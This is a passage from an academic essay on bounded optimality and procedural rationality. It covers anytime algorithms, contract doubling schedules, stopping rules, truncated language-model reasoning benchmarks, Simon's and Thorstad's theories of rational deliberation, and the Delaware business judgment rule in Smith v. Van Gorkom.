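Doubling the speed of the machine changes the values in exactly the same way as doubling the range of deadlines, so the assessor also has to decide what belongs to the machine. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, describes two ways to draw this boundary for a language model. One includes only the model and treats its prompts as input. The other includes the whole workflow, with a controller that writes the prompts, tests the answers and decides whether to try again. Whether an agent is bounded optimal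 depends on whether the model's trained weights belong to the machine or to the program. If they belong to the machine, the agent is compared only with other controllers that could use the same model, and a well-written controller may be close to the best. If they belong to the program, the comparison also includes every set of weights that would fit in the same memory, and probably no existing agent comes close to the best.

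An assessor could even describe the machine so narrowly that it can run only one program, which would be the best by default. Ortega and colleagues similarly point out that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective that it maximizes.

Sunehag responds by keeping the boundary fixed throughout each comparison. That prevents cheating but doesn't determine where the boundary should go. A reasonable rule is that the machine includes everything the party being assessed could not have changed. The weights are then part of the machine for a company that builds an agent on another company's model, but part of the program for the company that trained the model.

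### The designer's search

Das also objects that bounded optimality only shifts the burden of rationality to the designer, who will usually find the design problem intractable. The mail sorter is an exception because its programs are short lists of rules.

Sunehag describes a search that works for any finite set of programs, given training tasks whose answers a computer can check. A fallback procedure tries possible answers one by one until it finds a correct one. The designer alternates between running each candidate program and running the fallback, so every run ends even if the candidate never stops. The designer then keeps the candidate that needs the least total work. That candidate can't need more work than the fallback alone on the training tasks, but it may save no work on later ones. The search also takes far too long for programs of realistic size. There are more than two trillion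 programs of up to 40 bits, the length of a five-letter word.

Designers can delegate the search for a program to software, which also has limited time. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) discuss tools that choose a learning algorithm and its settings for a given dataset. They treat such a tool as an agent that must decide which candidates are worth training and testing, and they suspect that existing tools don't make this decision in a provably optimal way. We can then ask whether the tool is the best program for finding programs, and who found the tool, which leads to a regress of designers.

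Das replies that the designer at least has to solve her problem only once. Another reply uses Bales's distinction between a standard and a decision procedure. The regress of designers concerns how to find the best program, but a best program exists whether or not anyone finds it. By definition, then, the agent can attain bounded optimality, because its machine can run that program. The designer may still be unable to find it, so an overseer who finds that an agent falls short of bounded optimality has not yet shown that she did anything wrong.

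### Bad choices by good programs

Suppose an agent runs only the middle rule and the deadline arrives after four seconds. The agent has no answer and gets nothing, although the fast rule would have given it something. Its program was still bounded optimal. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a parallel in machine learning. A learner restricted to a family of prediction rules should adopt the one with the lowest expected error, even though that rule may not make the best prediction in every case.

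Russell accepts this consequence. He holds that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that we can ask only which configuration of the system would do best on average. This seems too strong, because an overseer can still compare an action's results with those of its alternatives. Railton makes this kind of comparison when he says that an act was wrong even though the disposition that led to it is the best one to have. Russell's argument does show that one bad action is no reason to replace the program.

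An assessor can't judge a single choice by applying bounded optimality to that case alone. The best program for a single known chess position stores the right move and plays it without searching, so any program that thinks about the position wastes time by comparison. Bounded optimality is useful for evaluating how a program thinks only if the environments are too varied for the program to store all the answers. To judge one choice, the assessor needs another standard, such as one for the procedure that produced it.

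### Checking that no program does better

Ortega and colleagues note a logical difference between "this option is good enough" and "this option is the best". Examining one option is enough to verify the first statement, but the second is about all the options. In bounded optimality, the options are all the programs that the machine can run.

Comparing even two programs can take many test runs. Suppose the quality of each rule in the three-rule example is its probability of giving the right answer, and an overseer wants to show by testing that the middle rule is better than the slow one. Their values differ by 0.04, and she would need about 900 runs of each program before that difference was twice its standard error.

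A proof can replace such tests. Russell and Subramanian prove that their method finds the best sequence of rules, so an overseer of the mail sorter only has to check the proof and confirm that its assumptions hold. But the proof applies to agents that run fixed lists of rules with known run times and qualities, and an agent built on a language model does not work that way.

It is easier to show that a program is not bounded optimal, because one better program for the same machine is enough. Das suggests using the best known program in models of economic behavior, where nobody can identify the best possible one. An overseer could adopt the same standard and could often check whether an agent meets it. But the verdict would depend on which programs people have invented so far, so an agent could meet the standard in March and fail it in April without having changed.

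### Problems with no best algorithm

There may be no best program unless the machine is finite, which limits the size of problems and programs. Russell and Subramanian consider tasks in which only a correct answer has value and an earlier answer is worth more. They show that a program for such a task is asymptotically bounded optimal exactly when it is an optimal algorithm in the usual sense, meaning that no other program has a worst-case running time on large problems that is shorter by more than a constant factor.

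Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no optimal algorithm. For every program that solves such a problem, another solves it far faster on all but finitely many inputs. The gap can be as large as one likes. For one such problem, every program has an alternative that needs only about 20 steps where the first needs a million, and only about 30 where the first needs a billion. No constant $k$ can make up for a gap that keeps growing, so no program for this problem is asymptotically bounded optimal.

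Blum constructed these problems for his proof, and his theorem doesn't exclude optimal algorithms for ordinary tasks such as sorting a list. The theorem also doesn't affect the strict notion. Only finitely many programs have any given length, so an endless series of faster programs must include longer and longer ones. A real machine has room for only finitely many of them, so one of those that fit is the best. Some of the programs that don't fit may be faster only on inputs too large for the machine to read.

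## Anytime algorithms: an answer at every moment

A designer who can't find the best program for a machine can still build one that has an answer ready whenever the agent has to stop computing and act. Such a program tends to give better answers the longer it runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named these programs anytime algorithms in 1988. For example, a route planner might start with an arbitrary tour of a van's delivery addresses and keep rearranging the stops to shorten it. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) describes these algorithms as useful when computing the optimal answer is infeasible or not worth the expense.

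Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein later distinguished two kinds of anytime algorithm. An interruptible algorithm returns its current answer whenever someone stops it. A contract algorithm receives its running time in advance and may have nothing useful to return before that time is up. For example, a planner with a 60-second contract might spend 50 seconds estimating travel times and only then look for a route. According to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), contract algorithms are typically much easier to design and maintain, so programmers often have a contract algorithm when they need an interruptible one.

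### When a monitor should stop the run

A performance profile gives the quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, represent it as a table of probabilities, which designers fill in from statistics on the algorithm's past runs. Let $\Pr(q \mid t)$ be the probability of reaching quality $q$ in time $t$, and $U(q,t)$ the utility of having an answer of that quality at that time. The best running time to set in advance is then

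$$t^* = \underset{t}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_q \Pr(q \mid t)\,U(q,t).$$

Suppose the route planner starts with a route worth 40. Each minute it has an even chance of finding one worth 60, which it can't improve further, and each minute of delay reduces the value by 5. Running for one minute yields 50 − 5 = 45 on average, running for two yields 55 − 10 = 45, and longer runs yield less. A monitor that checks the route every minute and stops the run when the better one appears will wait two minutes on average, for an average value of 60 − 10 = 50. But if each check reduces the value by 3, the average drops to 44. This is less than the 45 from a fixed run, so the planner should set its running time in advance.

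To find the best stopping rule, Hansen and Zilberstein use a second table, which gives the probability that an answer of quality $q$ will have quality $q'$ after one more time step $\Delta t$. They then work back from the last time step:

$$V(q,t) = \max\Big\{U(q,t),\ \sum_{q'} \Pr(q' \mid q, \Delta t)\,V(q', t+\Delta t)\Big\}.$$

The monitor stops the run when the first term is at least as large as the second. With 100 quality levels and 1,000 time steps, the calculation takes on the order of ten million operations. The designer does this calculation beforehand, so the agent only has to look up the result. Looking one step ahead is enough if checking takes negligible time and a step that isn't worthwhile now never becomes worthwhile later. The route planner meets the second condition.

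The lookup requires the quality of the current answer, which the monitor often can't measure. The shortest tour may have a length of 100 for one set of cities and 250 for another. A tour of length 260 is poor in the first case and nearly perfect in the second, but the monitor can't distinguish the two cases without the length of the shortest tour. Sometimes it can use a proven limit on the error instead.

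### Doubling the contract

An agent can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer contracts: 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. The contract of length $2^i$ ends after

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^i = 2^{i+1} - 1$$

seconds, and the next one ends at $2^{i+2} - 1$. If the interruption comes between those two moments, at time $t$, then $t < 2^{i+2} - 1$, and so

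$$2^i > \frac{t+1}{4}.$$

So from the first second on, the agent always has the result of a contract more than a quarter as long as the time elapsed. If the interruption comes at 1,000 seconds, the agent loses 489 seconds of work on the 512-second contract. It still has the result of the 256-second contract, which it finished at second 511, and 256 is just over a quarter of 1,000.

If each contract is $r$ times as long as the one before, the worst-case factor is $r^2/(r-1)$. Its minimum is 4, at $r = 2$, and it rises to 4.5 at both $r = 1.5$ and $r = 3$. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) notes that no other kind of schedule does better than 4.

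An algorithm given a quarter of the time can still produce an answer that is more than a quarter as good. Each neural network in the simulated mail sorter works like a contract algorithm, because it gives no answer until it finishes. A network that runs for 7 seconds reads 99.8 percent of zip codes correctly. If a doubling schedule is interrupted just before 7 seconds, its latest answer comes from the 2-second network, which reads 83 percent correctly. If it is interrupted just before 31 seconds, its latest answer comes from the 8-second network, which is almost always right.

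Forecasting the interruption time can reduce the factor to 2. If the agent expects the interruption at 1,000 seconds, it can adjust the schedule so that a 500-second contract ends exactly then. But if the interruption comes a moment early, the agent has only the result of the 250-second contract, and the factor is again almost 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every schedule is this fragile if it achieves a factor of 2 with a correct forecast and never exceeds 4. If the agent has a probability distribution over interruption times instead of a single forecast, a schedule can achieve a factor of about 2.77 on average.

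### One program for every deadline

Russell and Subramanian use the same construction for bounded optimality. Their universal program runs a series of specialists, each designed for a known deadline, and the deadlines double from one specialist to the next. In the three-rule example, the specialists for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds do nothing, run the fast rule, run it again, and run the slow rule, respectively. On a machine four times as fast, the series produces the fast rule's answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow rule's after 2.75. Those rules alone take 2 and 7 seconds on the original machine, so no program on that machine is ever ahead of the universal program on the faster one.

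The guarantee depends on the faster machine. On the original machine, with a deadline equally likely at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the series is worth only 0.16, while the best program is worth 0.25. A factor of four is enough only if every specialist is strictly the best for its deadline. If some specialist needs a machine three times as fast to match competing programs, the guarantee requires a machine 12 times as fast.

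An overseer can check from a log of start and finish times whether an agent followed a doubling schedule. The standard "from the first second on, have the result of a contract at least a quarter as long as the time used so far" is therefore well defined, attainable and checkable. But it covers only how the agent divides its time, so an agent could meet it with a contract algorithm that gives terrible answers.

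### Who decides when to stop

If the world or an overseer interrupts the agent, the agent never has to decide how long to think. It can follow a doubling schedule without estimating the value of the next computation, so the regress of deliberation doesn't start. The schedule gives a weaker guarantee than Ortega and colleagues assume for their interrupted agent, but a programmer can build it.

For random deadlines, Russell and Subramanian prove that the universal program is asymptotically bounded optimal if it stops when a "herald" arrives, a signal that the deadline has come. They prove a similar theorem for tasks without a herald in which an answer's value changes over time in a known way. There, the program stops when its answer reaches a set quality, called the "aspiration level". The right level is the quality that a specialist for the task would have reached when it acted, so whoever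 sets the level needs to know how long thinking is worthwhile.

For the route planner, the right level is 60 when each minute of delay subtracts 5 from a route's value, because another minute improves the route by 10 on average. If each minute subtracts 12, the planner should accept the route worth 40 immediately. The planner can't work out the right level from the routes alone, so someone else, usually the designer, has to set it. If she sets the wrong level and the agent stops there, the mistake is hers, because the agent did what she asked.

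### When nothing announces the deadline

Suppose an agent controls a valve on a chemical tank in which the pressure is rising. The tank will burst without warning at some unknown moment. Neither theorem covers this agent, because it has no herald and the harm from delay isn't known in advance. An anytime algorithm would always have a usable valve setting in memory, but the setting does no good until the agent applies it, and the pressure keeps rising while the agent computes.

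A faster machine can't make up for the missing deadline signal. A program with no information about the deadline has to act after a fixed amount of computing, say $s$ seconds on the original machine. On a machine $k$ times as fast, it acts after $s/k$ seconds, but its answer can still be only as good as $s$ seconds on the original machine allow. If longer runs always give better answers, a specialist for a late enough deadline, running on the original machine, will beat it however large $k$ is.

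The agent therefore needs probabilities. Suppose its current setting would end the danger and save 80 units of product, and another minute of computing would find one that saves 90. If a burst would destroy only the product, the agent should keep computing when the chance of a burst in that minute is below about 11 percent. If a burst would also do 1,000 units of damage, the threshold falls to about 0.9 percent. Someone has to estimate both the chance of a burst and the damage it would do. An overseer who sees only that the tank held can't tell whether the agent acted prudently or was just lucky.

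A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. If the valve is adjustable, the agent can apply a rough setting at once and refine it afterward. The designer could also keep the valve in a safe position while the agent computes, but this would reduce production.

### Language models cut off in mid-reasoning

Language models that reason at length before they answer are not interruptible algorithms, because stopping them early usually leaves no answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports tests in which the reasoning and the answer shared a limit of 512 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy fell below 6 percent unless the researchers tried to extract an answer from the unfinished text.

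In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) gave ten models 1,387 competition math problems, ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt. They turned off the models' thinking mode, but the prompt still asked for step-by-step reasoning. One problem asks for the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$, which is 97. Qwen3 8B found it in 1,478 tokens in one attempt. In another it answered 353 after 3,032 tokens, and in a third it was still testing 43 when it reached the limit. The table shows the overall results for four of the models.

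| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 532 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 1,229 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 1,062 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 595 |

Qwen2.5 almost always fails by giving a wrong answer. The stronger models mostly fail by not finishing, though Gemma 4 31B is an exception. Scoring only the finished responses would give Qwen3.5 9B 97.7 percent and Gemma 97.6 percent, ranking the less useful model first.

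Jiang and colleagues also estimate a kind of performance profile. From the text of a question, they predict how likely a model is to have answered correctly, answered wrongly or not finished at each point up to the limit. They use these predictions to choose a model and a token limit for each question in advance. At assumed prices, this reduced the average cost by 53 percent compared with a strong reference method, and lowered the share of correct answers from 97.3 to 96.4 percent.

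Unfinished responses can mislead researchers who don't check for them. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model seemed to commit to a wrong answer less often when it reasoned first, doing so in 45 to 95 percent of runs, depending on the condition. The researchers read 35 of the reasoning runs in which it had committed to no answer and found that 31 had reached the 1,024-token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model committed to a wrong answer in 85 to 100 percent of reasoning runs, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

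### Forcing an answer

Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget*, brought two small models closer to being interruptible. Each model had 2,048 tokens for each of 100 GSM8K problems. If it had not answered when 64 tokens remained, the system inserted an end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final answer:", then let the model continue. This raised the number of correct answers from 82 to 90 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and from 80 to 87 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

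Without the inserted text, the first model left 14 questions unanswered and the second left 12. With it, they answered all of these questions but got 6 and 5 of them wrong, respectively. A user who can easily try again may be better off with no answer than with a wrong one.

Unfinished reasoning can also contain more information than a forced answer reveals. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), researchers cut off reasoning at 1,500 tokens and had a separate model, Jev, answer from the text so far. On the questions where reasoning was cut off, Jev's answers were 8.6 points more accurate than forced answers.

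*SelfBudgeter* (2025) describes a model that works more like a contract algorithm. It outputs a token budget before it answers, or the user sets the budget. But a larger budget doesn't guarantee an answer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens of reasoning on a single call and exhausted its 64,000-token limit before completing the answer. Raising the limit didn't help, because the reasoning grew to fill it. At medium effort, the same model outperformed two others running at high effort.

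### Whether longer reasoning is better, and whether models can tell

Doubling the contract makes sense only if longer runs give better answers, which isn't always true of language models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) did find large drops in accuracy in six models as limits tightened from 32,000 to 1,000 tokens, with smaller drops for models that reasoned concisely. But more reasoning can also make answers worse. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026), which had models predict prosecutors' decisions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.77 out of 1 without reasoning, 0.72 at high effort and 0.45 at the highest setting.

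*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on problems from AIME 2025, a math competition. For 72 percent of the problems that drew both right and wrong answers, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong. This doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors, because a model that is stuck may write more and also fail more often. But in the paper's own tests on 500 math problems, the models often continued after reaching the right answer. One model found the answer in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

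They argue that models can tell when to stop but that the usual way of generating text hides this ability. Normally a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Huang and colleagues instead extend several chains of reasoning at once and keep those with the highest average log-probability per token,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the chain, and $k$ is the number of tokens so far. In these chains, the marker that ends the reasoning tends to rank first among the possible next tokens as soon as it appears among them. With four chains, the search answered 92 percent of 100 problems correctly, and its responses averaged 2,609 tokens. Normal generation got 84 percent with 3,419 tokens. Their method SAGE extends the chains by whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens, and they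 also use it in training so that a model reasons concisely in a single run.

The search itself doesn't save computation, because the token count includes only the chain it returns, not the others it extended. High confidence doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, and only someone who already has the correct answer can identify when a model first reached it. Chang and colleagues tested the rule of stopping at the first answer. The rule shortened the DeepSeek model's responses by 14 percent without lowering its score. It shortened the Qwen model's by only 2 percent and lowered its score from 83 to 82, because it cut off one response in which the model would have gone on to correct itself.

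## Procedural rationality: judging how the decision was made

A rule for when to stop reasoning can be sensible and still cut off a model that was about to correct its answer. Defending such a rule requires judging the method separately from the answer. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used "substantive rationality" for judging the answer and "procedural rationality" for judging the method.

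Behavior is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, whatever the agent was thinking. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements, a problem with one correct answer given the prices and contents of the foods. Procedural rationality concerns how the agent looks for that answer. In Simon's words, "Behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation."

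The two verdicts can differ. In experiments that Simon describes, people tried to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70 percent X and 30 percent O. Always guessing X would have been right 70 percent of the time. Most people looked for patterns instead and guessed X about 70 percent of the time, so they were right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. When one of them guessed O and an O appeared, the guess was right but the method was poor.

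### What "appropriate" can mean

If "appropriate" deliberation means the best available, the regress argument applies to procedures as it did to actions, and the standard would be as hard to check as bounded optimality.

Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution that no procedure can find with an acceptable amount of computation. He helped design a procedure for factories that repeatedly set their production level, where each decision affects later ones through the stock left over. A general method would have taken far too much computation, so Simon's team assumed that costs follow a quadratic formula, which made the optimum easy to calculate. They knew that real costs were only roughly quadratic, but they expected the model's optimum to be a good decision in the factory, better than managers would make without it.

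A procedure can be called "appropriate" if managers do better with it than they would without it. Someone can finish checking this, but the result doesn't show whether another procedure would do better still.

A community could also decide by convention which procedures are appropriate. The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that standards for limited agents will tend to be conventional, since several sets of rules may work equally well and the choice among them is arbitrary. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2023), David Thorstad replies that they need not be, since one can judge procedures by, for example, the accuracy of the beliefs they produce. He adds that the result of using a procedure once is largely luck, so a judge should look at its performance across many similar problems. The judge then has to decide which problems count as similar, a difficulty that Das raised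 for bounded optimality.

### Satisficing and the decision to stop

Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing, searching until an option meets a preset level and then taking it. According to Simon, expert chess players do this. They seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, and they stop when they find a move good enough for what they hope to get from the position.

*Rationality Within Reason* (1992) contrasts this stopping rule with that of a "subtle optimizer", who weighs further search against its cost, as in rational metareasoning. The optimizer must estimate the chance of finding a better option, the gain from finding it and the cost of looking. A satisficer may stop at the same point without making any of these estimates.

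Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) describes a traveler who books a conference hotel by satisficing. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast included. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. This takes little effort, but it treats $149 the same as $1, ignores anything not on her list, and never lets a room's strengths make up for its weaknesses. She may reject an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards program because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range.

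The philosopher Jon Elster criticized theories that base rationality only on optimality. *Rational-choice explanation* (Dascal, 1988) notes that he proposed satisficing as a better foundation. Elster also thought satisficing could end the regress. At some level, the agent should decide to stop deliberating and act, and satisficing makes that decision fully rational.

Thorstad agrees that agents should stop somewhere, but argues that Elster assumes what he needs to prove. Acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. Satisficing also involves choices. The traveler has to decide on her four conditions, the order in which to look at rooms, and when to lower her expectations, and she could deliberate about each.

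Like Icard's automatic check, Elster's proposal describes an agent that acts, so it answers the regress of deliberation. But it gives no reason to stop at one level instead of another. A designer could find a reason by testing agents that stop at different levels, but then the test results would justify the choice, not satisficing.

### Two paradoxes

The hotel booking is an example of what Thorstad calls the problem of rational irrationality. A method that seems rational led the traveler to a booking that seems irrational, and she would probably change the booking if someone pointed out what she had passed up. The economist Frank Knight accepted such cases in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort.

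Thorstad thinks a good solution has to explain why acting irrationally can't be rational, explain why people are nevertheless tempted to say that it can, and find some sense in which psychologists are right when they call an error-prone method rational.

Thorstad's other paradox is the metareasoning regress, which he presents, much as Lipman does, as a series of ever larger decision problems. He again sets three requirements for a solution. It should identify which of these problems a person faces, show that this problem typically has a rational answer, and make it plausible that someone with a limited mind could face it.

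### Letting the method decide

Simon's formula is an example of what Thorstad calls the way of indirection, which holds that an action is rational if it results from a rational procedure. The traveler's booking is then rational because her search was, and this removes the apparent paradox. Limit models like Lipman's and convergence arguments like those Mongin examined extend the idea to the regress by letting the rational choice at a high level determine everything at the levels below.

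Thorstad's main objection is that indirection forces a judge to give the same verdict on things that deserve different ones. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The right answer is 5 cents. People go wrong because they read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00".

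The answer and the quick reasoning behind it are both mistaken. The other possible fault is in metacognition, the way people monitor and control their own thinking. But people seem to notice the risk of error, since they take longer and feel less sure than on versions of the puzzle without the trap. They also have reason not to override every quick answer. Suppose that checking takes effort worth 2, an error loses 50, and quick reasoning fails on one in a hundred problems of this kind. Checking every time would then use effort worth 2 to prevent an average loss of 0.5, so even the best checking policy will sometimes let a wrong answer through.

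If the metacognition was rational, indirection implies that nothing irrational happened when someone bet on 10 cents, which is hard to believe. A defender of indirection could say that each action inherits its status only from the reasoning that directly produced it, so the 10-cent answer is irrational because the reasoning was. But the defender would have to explain why reasoning doesn't inherit its status from metacognition in the same way, and the bad hotel booking would still count as rational.

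### Lowering the standard

One way to weaken the standard is to require less of the action. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed that an act is right if its results are good enough, even if they aren't the best. Slote used satisficing as a standard for judging acts, whereas Simon used it as a procedure for making decisions. Slote's standard fits a shopper who takes any decent bottle of vinegar instead of comparing them for half an hour. It also makes the traveler's booking rational, since the room was satisfactory.

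But the standard permits too much. Slote imagined a homeowner who sells her house for a satisfactory price although she could ask for more without delay or added risk. Thorstad can't see how it is rational for her to turn down free money that she could at least give to charity. He also points out that people in psychology experiments tend to withdraw their answers when they learn of their errors, while Slote's standard suggests that they could often stand by them.

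Sometimes the action also seems to deserve blame. Thorstad describes a mother who takes out too large a loan because work, food and her children's schooling occupy all her attention. She may be using her attention as well as anyone could. She can't repay the loan, and her family loses its home. Thorstad thinks her family can blame her for the loan, which would make no sense if taking it had been rational.

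### A separate verdict at each level

Thorstad's own solution, the way of level separation, applies the same maximizing standard separately to actions, deliberation and metacognition. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility, and searching by satisficing is rational if no other way of searching does. The effort of searching counts when comparing search methods but not when comparing rooms.

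Suppose that, on average, comparing every room finds one worth 100 but uses time worth 40, while satisficing finds one worth 80 and uses time worth 5. Satisficing then nets 75 and comparing every room nets 60, so satisficing is the rational way to search if no other method does better. On this trip, however, it led the traveler to reject a room worth 95 and book one worth 60, so her booking was irrational.

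| What the judge assesses | Indirection | Level separation |
|---|---|---|
| Booking the worse hotel room | Rational | Irrational |
| Searching for a room by satisficing | Rational | Rational |
| Answering "10 cents" | Rational | Irrational |
| The quick reasoning behind that answer | Rational | Irrational |
| Not overriding the quick reasoning | Rational | Rational |

The levels still affect one another, since the value of a search method depends on which rooms it leads the traveler to book, but not on whether booking them is rational. A judge can therefore assess the booking before settling how the traveler should have searched, and nobody has to solve all the levels together. Thorstad rejects step 3 of the five-step regress argument, the claim that a verdict on behavior has to cover the choice of how to compute.

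This also meets his requirements for a solution to the regress. People face several decision problems, but only at the levels where they really have options, probably the first few. Each is an ordinary decision problem, and the answer to some may be to do nothing, because twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable. People also don't need to picture the hierarchy, since they can control their thinking by responding to a feeling of doubt.

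In the other paradox, the action is irrational however the agent arrived at it, so Knight was wrong about the action. Psychologists who call error-prone methods rational are right about the methods. Thorstad thinks people confuse the rationality of an action with that of the method behind it because they are eager to give credit for good deliberation.

Level separation doesn't guarantee that every level has a best option, and Thorstad leaves room for dilemmas in which one has none.

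### Which verdict should count

A judge who accepts every verdict still has to decide how to use them. Suppose the judge believes that people should be housed unless they lost their homes through their own irrational choices. The mother then has a claim to a home if the relevant choice is how she used her attention, but not if it is the loan. Thorstad raises this case himself and recommends giving procedures at least as much emphasis as actions in most contexts, but that doesn't settle her claim.

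An overseer who rewards a software agent has the same problem. Rewarding it only for the quality of the rooms it books favors comparing every room, which is the worse method once time counts, but if she rewards only the search method, she can't penalize a bad booking. The best reply is that she can use the two verdicts for different purposes, canceling the booking because it was a mistake and keeping the program because its method is sound. This works when she can respond to each separately. A trainer who has to give the whole episode a single score must decide how much weight to give the process and the result, even if one of them gets none, and level separation doesn't supply those weights.

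The standards can also conflict. In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an exchange about Thorstad's later book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Jeremy Shipley describes a magistrate who can't both perform the best act and follow the best general principle of justice. He leaves open whether this conflict is a flaw in the theory or a fact about life. A standard that requires an agent to be rational at every level, every time, may therefore be impossible to meet. In the hotel example, the best search method sometimes leads to an irrational booking, and any method that prevented this would be worse overall.

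Z Quanbeck argues in the same symposium that a maximizing standard is too demanding for Thorstad's own purpose, which is to show that much apparently biased thinking is rational. A shortcut can be fairly accurate for little effort without being the best thing the person could have done. For example, someone reading celebrity gossip could almost always be investigating something more valuable. Quanbeck would add less demanding kinds of rationality, such as success in reaching one's own goals. Thorstad answers that every maximizing theory is hard to comply with, and that picking the best option by one's own goals may be no easier. He also suggests treating rationality as a matter of degree, since people can often identify good options even when they can't identify the best one.

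Degrees would also help an overseer. She could report that satisficing beats full comparison by 15, rather than certify that it was the best way to search. Simon expected roughly this kind of result from his factory procedure.

### How Delaware judges company directors

American courts have long judged limited agents by their procedures. Company directors make many decisions in little time, and shareholders may sue them when one turns out badly. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision served the company. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's summary of the law, the rule applies even to decisions that prove unwise. Directors must inform themselves, but they "cannot spend forever" on each decision and need to review only the information that matters.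 Courts look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they sought expert advice.

The rule can protect very poor decisions. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* cites a New York court that cleared the directors of American Express, although they had no convincing reason for giving up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), by contrast, the Delaware Supreme Court faulted directors for how they approved a sale. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a railcar leasing company whose shares traded at about $38. He suggested to the investor Jay Pritzker that Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share. Van Gorkom had based that price on what a buyer could finance, not on an estimate of the company's value. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days.

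The board met on Saturday, September 20, 1980, and most of the directors came without knowing why. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes about a merger agreement that he hadn't read. The directors had no written summary of its terms and no documents to support the price. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair range. They approved the sale after about two hours, and Van Gorkom, who still hadn't read the agreement, signed it that evening at a party for the opening of the opera season.

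*'Smith v. Van Gorkom' on its 15th anniversary* (2000) puts the price at 39 to 62 percent above the market price, depending on the method of calculation. The court nevertheless found the directors grossly negligent because of how they made the decision. It judged whether they were informed on September 20 only by what they could reasonably have known that day, and refused to count what they learned over the next four months. The substance of the deal determined the damages, which the court tied to the fair value of the shares.

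Requiring "appropriate" deliberation doesn't lead to a regress here, because the court asked only whether the directors had fallen far below the care expected of them, not whether they had used the best procedure. This is Thorstad's way of weakening the standard, applied to procedures instead of actions. A court can use minutes and testimony to check whether directors met such a minimum, though judges may still disagree. In this case, the lower court had found the board sufficiently informed, and some of the Supreme Court's judges dissented. A minimum also can't distinguish a barely adequate procedure from an excellent one.

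The ruling caused an uproar, and the price of directors' liability insurance rose sharply. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness. Such exemptions are now standard, so directors still have a duty to decide carefully but rarely pay anything for breaching it. Open Casebook calls the case the only one in which Delaware courts made directors with no conflict of interest pay damages for carelessness, and says a court probably wouldn't do so on the same facts today. *The Delaware Way* defends the leniency by arguing that shareholders don't want directors to avoid worthwhile risks for fear of a lawsuit.

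### Answering for mistakes

The court also asked whether the directors had corrected their mistake afterward. They met again on October 8 and approved changes to the agreement without seeing them. The changes made it harder for Trans Union to accept a better offer, and the court ruled that the board's later efforts had not corrected the mistake.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) focuses on how an agent responds to its errors, and argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. It isn't necessary because an agent can be accountable for breaking a norm only if it has broken it, and limited agents can't avoid every error. It isn't sufficient because an agent may conform to a norm without being committed to it. For example, an AI model trained to refuse certain requests can behave well until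 someone sets two of its norms, such as honesty and harmlessness, against each other. A committed agent accepts criticism when it falls short and tries to do better.

Commitment is hard to observe in a machine, so Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioral test. An agent is committed to a goal if, when its resources change, it still pursues the goal as well as they allow. A committed hotel-booking agent given half its usual time should switch to whatever search works best in that time. The more its resources can change before it fails this test, the stronger its commitment.

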